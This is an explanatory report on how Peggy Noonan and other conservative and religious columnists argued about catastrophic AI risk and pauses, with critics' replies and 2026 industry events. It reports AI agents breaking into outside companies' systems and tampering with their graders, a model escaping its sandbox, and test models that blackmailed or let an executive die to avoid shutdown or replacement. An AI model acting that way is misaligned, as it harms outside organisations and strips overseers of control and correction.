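# Conservative and religious columnists on the catastrophic risks of AI

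## The columnists, the risk and the two camps they are compared with

Since 2023, several right-of-center and religious columnists in the American press have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could end in disaster, and that governments or the companies building it should slow it down. The most prominent are Peggy Noonan of The Wall Street Journal and Ross Douthat of The New York Times. David Brooks, David French and Timothy Carney have also written about the subject. Their position is awkward on the American right because President Donald Trump has refused to rein in AI and many of his allies in the technology business want it built faster. The columnists also differ from the philosophers and computer scientists who first took up AI disaster as a cause, most of whom argue in secular terms.

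### The writers

Noonan, a Roman Catholic, wrote speeches for President Ronald Reagan before she became a columnist. Her conservatism puts her at odds with the present Republican Party. In *The Case for a Historic Wave*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, Noonan (2026) hoped for a Republican defeat heavy enough to let the party rebuild. She listed AI "and the calamities it makes possible" among voters' worries.

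Douthat has been an opinion columnist at the Times since April 2009 and hosts its show "Interesting Times," according to *Ross Douthat*, a profile from the Institute for Human Ecology at the Catholic University of America. He began life as an Episcopalian, moved with his family through charismatic Protestantism and became a Catholic at 17, as he recounted in Catholic World Report's *A Cultural Conservative at the New York Times?*. In an interview for WORLD's *Ahead of the Times*, he called himself "the token reactionary Catholic" at the paper.

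Brooks wrote for the Times for 22 years. The media critic Dan Kennedy, who reported his departure in *Pundits moving on* (2026), calls him a center-right columnist. In his farewell column, Brooks joked about how little success his "moderate conservative political philosophy" had had. The Garrison Center, a libertarian site, quoted the passage in *Bon Voyage, David Brooks (and Let Laissez-Faire Come Back!)* (2026). Brooks became a staff writer at The Atlantic in February 2026, so his later pieces are magazine articles. He grew up Jewish and has written about coming to Christian belief as an adult.

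French is an evangelical Christian and a lawyer who argued religious liberty cases. PBS (2023) introduced him as a conservative commentator who had taken a stand against Trump. He joined the Times in January 2023 after working at National Review and The Dispatch. In its announcement, which Editor & Publisher carried, the paper presented him as an expert on "the law, faith and politics."

Carney, a Catholic, writes for the conservative Washington Examiner. Carney's September column, *On Wendell Berry* (2026), draws on the Kentucky farmer and essayist to discuss human limits in the age of AI.

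All five have made their case in signed opinion pieces, which give the author's own opinion. A newspaper's opinion appears in its editorials, which are usually unsigned. An editorial board, a small group of opinion editors and writers, decides what position they take. When Noonan calls for a halt to AI development, she speaks for herself and not for the Journal, whose board is free to argue the opposite.

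### Catastrophic risk and its three routes

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that it causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or the collapse of vital systems such as power and water. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. A disaster can easily be catastrophic without being existential. For example, humanity would survive the catastrophe Noonan imagined in an October 2026 column, in which AI agents hack the electric grid that serves Chicago so thoroughly that it takes months to restore.

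Writers on the subject usually describe three routes to catastrophe: misuse, loss of control and concentration of power.

The simplest risk is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses an AI system to do harm that would otherwise have been beyond its skill or means, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. The system does what its user asks. The size of the danger also depends partly on the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that it depends on which safeguards a company builds and how it tests them.

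People could lose control of an AI system even if nobody intends harm. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out their behavior rule by rule, and what a system learns to pursue may differ from what its developers meant. Work on closing that gap, so that AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions, is called alignment. A gap that hardly matters in a program that only answers questions matters more in an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. It would matter most in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task, because people could not count on noticing its errors or being able to stop it. Many researchers also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human guidance, because capability might then grow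 faster than anyone's ability to check it.

On the third route, the AI may work as designed and harm no one by accident, but the company, government or small group within either that controls it gains so much power that elections, courts and rivals can no longer restrain them. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. Machines that could do the work of all three would weaken that check. Amodei discussed this risk in a January 2026 essay, where he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Quartz read the essay as a warning that such power grows faster than the institutions meant to contain it.

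Other lists divide the dangers of AI differently. In September 2026 Noonan relayed one from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who helped create the technology, in a column that Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reprinted as *Trump is in denial about AI's danger*. Hinton named bad actors, AI itself taking over, and "negligent harm," such as a system that urges a teenager toward suicide. The first two correspond to misuse and loss of control. Negligent harm can be terrible without being catastrophic in the sense above, and he did not list concentration of power. The columnists move among all these dangers, often within a single piece. It helps to ask which one a passage is about, because a rule that keeps terrorists away from a powerful model, for example, does not stop the company that owns it from becoming too strong.

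### The tech right and effective altruism

The tech right consists of technology investors, founders and their political allies who support the American right and oppose most limits on AI. Many of them hold some form of accelerationism, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible because delay does more harm than speed. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, is the member most relevant to religious columnists because he uses the Antichrist as a symbol of a world government that stops technology. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is the deceiver who rules before the end of the world. The tech right label fits some people poorly. Elon Musk, a founder with close ties to the American right, signed a public call for an AI pause in 2023 and spoke in favor of a slower pace in 2026.

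Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and much of its early work concerned global poverty. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk, usually because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, and on the many people who may live then, matter greatly to what we should do now. Effective altruists often reason by expected value, weighting how good or bad an outcome would be by how likely it is.

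### The events behind the columns

The columns began as a response to two public appeals in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. An AI pause is a deliberate halt, voluntary or enforced, in building more powerful AI systems. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce, while other AI research continued. The letter cited human cloning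 and eugenics as proof that societies can hold back a technology. It also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders," a concern about power that was separate from the fear of machines escaping control.

Musk signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The Decoder also listed several eminent researchers among the signers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

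No major laboratory paused. OpenAI preferred to keep releasing models and learn from each one, and the science writer Ronald Bailey defended that approach in the libertarian magazine Reason. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, Bailey (2023) objected that the signers were asking for nearly perfect foresight, which people have never had. The mass famines that forecasters expected in the 1970s did not come, and neither did the moon colonies. He also doubted that China would join. Noonan, by contrast, objected that the proposed pause was too short and wanted one lasting several years.

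A much shorter appeal followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes it in full, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 scientists and executives signed it, according to IT Brew (2023). They included Hinton and Bengio and, more strikingly, the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did its head of AI research, Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner.

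The statement committed its signers to very little, since it contained no deadline and no request that anyone stop. The head of an AI laboratory could therefore sign it and keep building, and Amodei has since explained why he saw no contradiction. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The statement's lasting value to the columnists was as testimony, because after May 2023 a newspaper writer with no technical training could point out that the people building AI had themselves named extinction as a possible outcome.

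In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more sweeping appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

A run of incidents in 2026 changed the argument, as companies' own AI agents got into outside computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, drawing on the Associated Press, gives the sequence. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found intrusions by Claude into three organizations. Meta reported a case in August, and in September Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems the previous May. Late that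 month the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents on a Canadian government website, though it would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

The evidence these cases provide about loss of control is open to dispute. Several happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the developers had set the system to attack something, and Meta blamed a faulty test setup that had left its model with internet access. One could blame such failures on careless engineering. Amodei granted that the Hugging Face episode hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he thought the agents' behavior mattered more than the harm. They had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them and that were unrelated to their task, and they had tried to tamper with the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a period that has not yet ended, a more capable group of agents,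 no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Heath (2026) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training work in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September the company delayed training of its most powerful models after another breach of its safeguards, and it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses covered only OpenAI's own work and fell far short of the industry-wide halt that the 2023 signers wanted.

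Amodei's essay appeared in the middle of that September. He said the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in AI development had changed his mind about speed. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm the result, rather than halting training.

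Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call, but he expected research to continue at much the same speed while companies withheld new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments were less receptive. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

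Other critics asked why anyone should trust the man making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He also questioned whether the industry should police itself. From the right, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejected an AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because four more countries had acquired the bomb since that treaty took effect and hackers in China were already using AI tools of the kind a new treaty would try to contain.

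Most recently, on November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still described a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the forum writer StanislavKrym (2026) calls the delay a pause, a word Amodei avoids. There is some justification for this, since a company that deliberately stops work on a more powerful model has paused, if only briefly and alone.

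By Amodei's reckoning, six weeks is a substantial concession, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its significance also depends on how fast the interrupted work was moving. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

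On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported both announcements alongside a dispute over whether people should stay in charge at all. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems without fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI.

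## Peggy Noonan's 2023 columns for a pause of several years

Noonan wrote *A Six-Month AI Pause?* for The Wall Street Journal in the same week as the open letter calling for that pause. She accepted the signers' account of the danger but thought six months was far too short. In a second column about three weeks later, she explained in religious terms why she did not trust the people building the technology. Preaching Today, which excerpted that column for use in sermons as *A.I. in the Garden of Eden*, dates it to April 20, 2023.

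### The March column

Noonan began by saying that companies were racing each other, that almost no rules applied, and that the people who made AI systems understood how they worked only up to a point. She could cite people in the field for this last claim, because the open letter described "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

She then listed recent alarms. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had steered Microsoft's Bing chatbot away from ordinary queries and toward its "shadow self," and it wrote about hacking computers and stealing nuclear codes, said it loved him and urged him to leave his marriage. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger had asked in the Journal what would happen if nobody could completely control the technology. When CBS News asked Hinton whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable."

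The Roose episode is the weakest evidence of these. A program trained on human writing will produce lines about a dark inner self if someone coaxes it to, and they do not show that it wants anything. But the episode did show that Microsoft had released a product whose behavior it had not foreseen. Noonan was struck by how breezily the company thanked its users for finding the flaws.

Noonan shared the letter's objection to unelected tech leaders and put it more harshly. She argued that the men who built the internet were now the only ones setting AI's moral limits, simply because they were building it, so she looked at how they had behaved before. The Journal had reported that Meta knew Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls, kept the research secret and changed almost nothing. Google had been accused of monopoly, of trying to hide an accidental exposure of user data, and of spying on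 employees who were organizing protests. The internet's inventors had promised greater wisdom and understanding, but she thought much of what went wrong instead came from their need to be the richest and most powerful people in history.

The column's central claim is that "AI will be as benign or malignant as its creators." Noonan judged the creators morally shallow and some of them sociopaths, so she wanted development stopped for "a few years" while a "World Congress" considered what to do. She did not say who would belong to the congress, what it would decide or what would end the pause. The open letter did set a condition for resuming work on powerful systems, which was that people be confident the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

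### The apple with a bite taken out

Noonan's *Artificial Intelligence in the Garden of Eden* began with Apple's logo, a bitten apple. Steve Jobs told his biographer that without the bite it would look like a cherry. Noonan believed him, but suggested that he had also expressed something unknowingly, drawing on Carl Jung's idea of a collective unconscious, a store of symbols that whole societies share. In Genesis, the serpent tells Eve that the forbidden fruit will make her like God. She and Adam eat it, feel shame for the first time and are expelled from the garden. Noonan followed St. Augustine in reading this as a story about pride, which he called "the craving for undue exaltation."

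Noonan wrote that developing AI "is biting the apple." She believed that the people who create and fund it want to be God, possibly without knowing it. As evidence, she cited the phrase "God-like AI," which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in a Financial Times warning about the technology. She also cited a boast by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he would make Google "dance," which she found in an essay for TIME by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The rest of her evidence was her own impression, after thirty years of reading and watching Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and their peers, that they were brilliant at inventing technology and that vanity led them to think they were brilliant at everything.

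*Milton's Apple and Ours*, a First Things essay on *Paradise Lost*, treats Apple's logo as the fatal bite in Eden, as Noonan does. Preaching Today's sermon excerpt from Noonan includes the apple and the pride but omits her demand that Silicon Valley lose its control of AI.

The philosopher Ben Bayer of the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes Rand's philosophy of reason and capitalism, replied to Noonan in New Ideal with *If Creating AI Is 'Playing God,' Make the Most of It*. He pointed out that she had no real evidence about anyone's unconscious desires. Critics had also accused doctors of playing God over anesthesia and in vitro fertilization, he wrote, and if that was what the phrase meant, people should do more of it. He also accused her of distorting Genesis. In her version the serpent promises Eve that she will know everything, which Bayer thought would be foolish to want, but in Genesis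 it offers the knowledge of good and evil, which he thought any honest person should want. He also argued that Augustine considered Adam's exaltation "undue" only because Adam had disobeyed a command.

Bayer is right about the unconscious, since a reader cannot check a claim about it, and Hogarth's phrase is poor support because he used it to warn people. Bayer is less convincing on the texts. The serpent in Genesis does promise Eve that the fruit will make her like God, which is the half of the promise that Noonan needed. In the passage both of them cite, Augustine goes on to explain undue exaltation as the soul's turning away from God to become its own end, which is close to Noonan's complaint about men who answer to nobody.

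Some people in the industry have said openly what Noonan could only guess they felt unconsciously. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, recounts how a founder of AGI House, a group home for AI developers, responded to a papal letter on AI. He told a New York Times reporter that AI would achieve what religions claim for their deities, and that "it displaces God." He is only one man, though, and does not run a leading laboratory.

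Bayer's own example of technology gone wrong was Walter Freeman, who promoted a form of lobotomy despite poor results and the opposition of more experienced colleagues. Hundreds of people died. Bayer blamed "criminally foolhardy ignorance" rather than playing God. But Freeman's disregard for people who knew better fits what Noonan meant by pride, and she had complained about ignorance in March.

### What a builder's character can show

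If Noonan is right that the people building AI have bad character, how much that matters depends on which danger she has in mind. It is directly relevant to misuse, since a company that hid its research on teenage girls might also hide what its model could do for a terrorist. It is also relevant to concentration of power, because people who crave power shouldn't be given more of it.

Noonan's argument about the makers' character shows much less about loss of control. If developers cannot reliably determine what a system learns to pursue, then even conscientious developers could build a dangerous one, and it need not resemble them. Her opening claim that the makers do not understand their systems is therefore hard to reconcile with her later claim that the systems will be as good or bad as the makers. The later claim also gives some false comfort, because it implies that better people would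 produce a safe AI. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME argued that the central danger comes after AI becomes smarter than humans, and better conduct at Microsoft would not remove that danger. Character matters here only indirectly. Careless or greedy developers test less and hide more, so a fault that any developer might have produced is less likely to be found in time.

Her evidence far better supports a more modest conclusion, that the builders should not decide alone. A conflict of interest is reason enough for that, even if none of them is a sociopath. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* argues, in response to Amodei's proposals of September 2026, that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to judge its risks or to decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example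 of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Competition can lead ordinary managers to the kind of behavior that Noonan blamed on vanity.

A pause of a few years would change neither the AI builders' characters nor their incentives. Only the world congress in Noonan's plan would take the decision away from them, and she described it less than any other part. She also quoted, against Silicon Valley, Kant's line that nothing straight was ever made from the crooked timber of humanity, but that line applies to the delegates to a congress as well.

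Noonan remarked in passing that the tech leaders were "more or less figures of the left" and that this had always affected their decisions. That description of the industry's loyalties was soon out of date. Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had prominent places at Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, and Trump went on to defend the industry against demands that he restrain it. By September 2026 Noonan was writing, in the column that Mint reprinted, that Democrats had moved to make AI safety their own issue. Her distrust of the builders does not depend on their party. If anything, men who move toward whoever holds power look more like the self-seekers she described than like ideologues. But her hint that their left-wing politics was part of the danger is less convincing now, and conservatives have begun to hint the same about the people who want to slow down.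 The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) introduced Amodei as an effective altruist and said he must be the country's most annoying chief executive.

### The reply on China

Noonan wrote in the Eden column that whenever she said AI must be curbed, the conversation turned immediately to China. The objection, which Vice President J.D. Vance has since repeated, is that if Americans stop and the Chinese do not, China will have the most powerful AI. Noonan responded by asking whether, if China kills people and harvests their organs for transplant, Americans must start doing the same.

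This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a rival's conduct makes the same conduct acceptable. It also holds if the main danger is loss of control, because a system that escapes its makers' control is no safer if they are American, and nobody gains by building it first.

The analogy does not address what worries most people who bring up China, which is what China could do to other countries with a lead in AI. Refusing to harvest organs does not make Americans weaker when China continues, but if they stopped building AI, they might face a rival with better weapons and better means of breaking into their computers. The analogy also assumes that building AI is wrong, which is in dispute. Killing people for their organs is wrong however carefully it is done, whereas if building AI is wrong, it is because of the risk.

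Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and opponents of a pause have used it. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against such weapons and raced ahead with them. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so one side did hold back while the other cheated. But holding back did not prove fatal, and Moscow's secret program did not win it the Cold War. However, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it is unclear what would serve as a deterrent against a superintelligence.

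The objection has become harder to answer since 2023. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argued that Beijing would welcome an AI treaty because it intended to cheat. The institute expected American courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies did not. If so, even the world congress from Noonan's March column would work in China's favor. Beijing's conduct since then does not fit this argument very well. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook," which is odd if his government wanted limits it could secretly break. But Beijing may have objected only to limits written by Americans.

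Noonan could have given a more practical answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a debate among people who take AI risk seriously, describes a plan that the participants largely shared. Governments would ban models above a certain size, enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and stop selling those chips to countries that stayed out. The plan would therefore constrain China as well as America, though how well it would work depends on how soon China could make enough good chips of its own.

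Reaching decisive AI first may be dangerous in itself. The forum essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* points out that the Soviet Union could tolerate falling behind in the Cold War because even a weaker arsenal could destroy every large American city. Had the Americans begun to build a device that could shoot down every Soviet missile, Moscow would have had to act before they finished it. A country close to decisive AI might put its rivals in the same position. This supports Noonan's instinct that "we've got to beat them" is not a sufficient answer, though the essay argues from consequences, which her analogy leaves out. Her two columns also differ on what she wanted. In March she called for everyone to take part, while in the Eden column she implied that America should hold back even if China would not. She never said which she would choose if a congress failed.

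### The free-market replies of 2023

Apart from Bayer, the free-market critics were criticizing the open letter, not Noonan. The pause she proposed was longer and vaguer than the letter's, so most of their objections apply more strongly to her proposal. Meyer's (2023) Fortune article, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, noted that the big laboratories had said little in response to the letter and that much of the commentary was critical.

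Bailey defended OpenAI's gradual releases by appealing to trial and error. Altman hoped the releases would leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right." Bailey thought a moratorium would certainly delay the benefits of AI, and he doubted it would make AI safer. But trial and error is a good method only when people survive the errors, and by speaking of "one shot" Altman conceded that some mistakes might not allow a second attempt. Bailey's list of failed predictions also includes optimistic ones as well as pessimistic ones, since neither the famines nor the 10 million driverless cars had arrived. That record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including optimistic ones.

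Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) credits the AEI piece to Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole. They emphasized what would be lost through a delay. While serving on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission, they had heard researchers at the Cleveland Clinic describe AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. They also expected AI to help run nuclear reactors and make energy cheaper. They argued that existing law could handle most of the risks, because consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and the courts already applied to software, and that new rules could follow as actual problems appeared. They wrote that people most needed a pause on "dystopian AI thinking."

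Much of this criticism did not apply to the letter, which would have left most AI work alone. It is stronger against Noonan, who asked for a pause in AI's development without saying which AI. The legal argument is sound for harms that come one at a time. A regulator can recall a faulty medical device after the first injuries, but not a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers or that strangers have already downloaded.

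Bloomberg's editors, whom Technology Liberation Front quotes with approval, wrote that a six-month pause would do little harm and little to stop progress, but that it seemed likely to grow into a general opposition to progress. Noonan's demand for a pause of several years is close to what they feared. She would have replied that six months was too short because, as they said, it would change so little.

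### "Nothing fundamentally broke"

After three years without a pause, the critics had a new argument. In *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, published on April 7, Koopman and Frazier (2026) opposed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building of data centers. Chris Koopman runs the Abundance Institute, which favors rapid technological progress, and Kevin Frazier is a senior fellow there. They wrote that six periods of six months had passed since the open letter, and that AI had sped up and "nothing fundamentally broke." They argued that the systems had proved testable, that the institutions using them had kept them in check, and that any trouble had come from familiar human failures, "not systems escaping human control."

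Fifteen weeks later OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and other laboratories later reported intrusions of their own. These reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that institutions had their systems under control. Koopman and Frazier could answer that careless engineers had left systems unsecured, which would make it a human failure after all, but their argument depended on the engineers not being careless.

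Other parts of the April claim remained true after the summer. Koopman and Frazier had said that AI had not seized critical infrastructure or destabilized a government, and the summer's incidents did neither. Nothing had broken, if "broke" means lasting harm to society. But the incidents were a kind of failure that Koopman and Frazier had ruled out, though at a scale people could cope with.

They also treated the letter as a failed prediction, "wrong six times over." The signers had proposed six months as the length of a pause, not as a deadline for catastrophe. Noonan gave no date either. She wrote that "Something bad is going to happen," a warning too vague to be proved false. For the same reason, the Hugging Face attack does little to prove her right. It is more relevant to her narrower claim in March that the makers could not fully control what they had made.

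Koopman and Frazier's other main charge was that in three years nobody, including the signers, had proposed a workable system of rules that a pause would make time for. But the Future of Life Institute had followed its letter with a policy report, the chip controls that Astral Codex Ten describes were under discussion in 2023, and advocates of a halt have presented a treaty. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on that proposal, cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He says these show only that governments have done similar things before, not that a ban on superintelligence would be routine. Koopman and Frazier did write "feasible," and one can doubt that any of these plans is, but it is wrong to say that nobody has offered a plan.

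### Treaties, and the case after the summer

The Washington Free Beacon took the question of feasibility more seriously in August 2026, when it argued against both the Sanders bill and an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It conceded more than Koopman and Frazier had, saying that AI had become so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Trump had moved that summer from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of new models. But it objected that treaties achieve less than people credit them with. It said most American allies did without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, Israel built one when it was unsure of American support, and the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. The foreign policy writer Mike Watson had made a similar objection in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed* in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested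 an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A column that ArcaMax carried draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Around 1960, 13 countries had nuclear weapons or were pursuing or considering them, and their number seemed certain to grow. Today nine have them and two more are pursuing or considering them. This is consistent with the Free Beacon's count, which covered countries that got the bomb after the treaty, because the ArcaMax column also counted those that might have and did not. Neither count can separate the treaty's effect from that of American protection, and the two probably worked together. For AI, the harder question is what inspectors would look for. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make, but a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The Chinese hackers whom the Free Beacon cited had used a freely downloadable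 model against Taiwanese government websites.

The editorial ended by warning against unilateral disarmament. This is a fair criticism of the Sanders bill, which would bind only America and its exports, and of Noonan's Eden column, but not of her call in March for the whole world to take part.

The breaches did not change the free-market case much. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) called in September for a pause on the panic instead of on AI, much as Orrell, Thierer and Meserole had three years before. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalled that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that now looks primitive, in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director. "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization," the piece said, but OpenAI had said at the time that it was worried about fake news, impersonation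 and spam. The piece's argument about motive was stronger. Large companies can bear the cost of rules that would ruin a small competitor, so a slowdown might suit those already ahead. Noonan distrusted the same companies but concluded that they should have less freedom to build.

Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) proposed a remedy that needs no treaty or congress. There is some precedent. In 1975, according to Homeland Security News Wire, researchers met at Asilomar in California and did much to keep work on recombinant DNA from advancing faster than their understanding of its risks. But they were scientific rivals. Commercial rivals seldom hold back, and Anthropic, an exception, delayed for only six weeks.

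## Peggy Noonan's 2026 columns and her dispute with Trump's AI policy

In 2023, Noonan called for a pause of several years, relying heavily on a strange chatbot conversation and the character of the people in charge. By 2026 she could cite AI developers' own accounts of what their systems had done, and her main opponent was a Republican president. She had no remedy in February of that year, but by November she had a list of measures that a legislature could enact.

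### The February column and Matt Shumer

In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, Noonan compared the public to people on a beach who see a huge wave coming and don't know which way to run. The column ran in the Journal on February 14, according to *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026), a blog post from the next day. Noonan drew most of it from two essays, one by Amodei and one by Matt Shumer, an AI executive and investor.

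Noonan drew her material on catastrophe from Amodei's 19,000-word essay. He wrote that AI had struggled to write code in 2023 and was now writing much of Anthropic's. The company's testers had seen models deceive, blackmail and scheme, especially when told to shut down. He expected AI to be able to help design weapons and worried most about biological ones. Noonan thought his warnings carried weight because he usually dismisses "doomers." But she also suspected him of preparing an excuse, and said AI chiefs were good at "the warning that offloads responsibility."

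Some of her other evidence was weaker. The founder of a website where AI models talk to one another had called them a new species smarter than people, but he had an interest in promoting his site. An Anthropic employee had said that most models in one test were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive who planned to replace them die. That is alarming, but the researchers had invented the situation to find out whether a model would go that far, so the result is little evidence of how often models do such things in ordinary use.

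Shumer's essay, "Something Big Is Happening," had spread widely on X that week. He wrote that progress had sped up in 2025 and that developers had used AI to help create two major models released that February. He had been directing AI in his own work for months, but he said it could now do the work without him and showed something that felt "like judgment. Like taste." He expected the same to happen to lawyers, financial analysts and anyone else who works mainly on a screen. During earlier waves of automation, factory workers could retrain for office jobs and shop workers could move into logistics. Shumer thought retraining would not offer the same escape from AI, because AI was also getting better at whatever people retrained to do. He advised readers to start using the best models seriously and to rely on what was hardest to replace, such as long-standing trust, physical presence and the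 legal responsibility that goes with a license.

*Peak AI Panic is Back* calls Noonan's column gripping but complains that by the second half she was just paraphrasing Shumer. The complaint is fair. She repeated his forecasts about one profession after another without questioning any of them, and writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed his claims. Shumer was generalizing from software, where a program either runs or fails and an AI system can check its own work within seconds, whereas a badly drafted contract may look fine until a court reads it years later. He also invests in AI, and investors gain when people believe it will soon transform every office.

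Shumer's claim that progress was speeding up has held up better, since METR later estimated that Anthropic's work on its models was moving at about twice the previous year's pace. The objection to Shumer hardly affects the column's case for catastrophic risk, because his essay was mostly about jobs. Amodei's warnings about weapons and deceptive models don't depend on Shumer's employment forecasts.

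The column's larger weakness is its ending. Noonan wondered whether AI's creators were still in control of what they had made, and repeated a question Douthat had asked Amodei that week, whether those creators were on our side. She described the public watching the wave with "resigned terror," perhaps with no high ground to run to. She proposed no pause or congress and did not mention Trump. Comparing AI to a tsunami made resignation seem natural, because laws can't stop a tsunami, but companies build AI one model at a time and can decide not to build the next one.

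### Trump at the United Nations

By September Noonan had stopped sounding resigned. In the column that Mint reprinted, she said it was "unbelievably strange" that so many observers accepted that nobody could make AI safe. She was angry mainly at Trump, who had just spoken about AI to the United Nations General Assembly.

Trump granted that AI brought challenges, but he called the people who warn of its dangers conspiracists and fearmongers. He said they were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years, and he also linked them to the "Russia hoax" and to open borders. He expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

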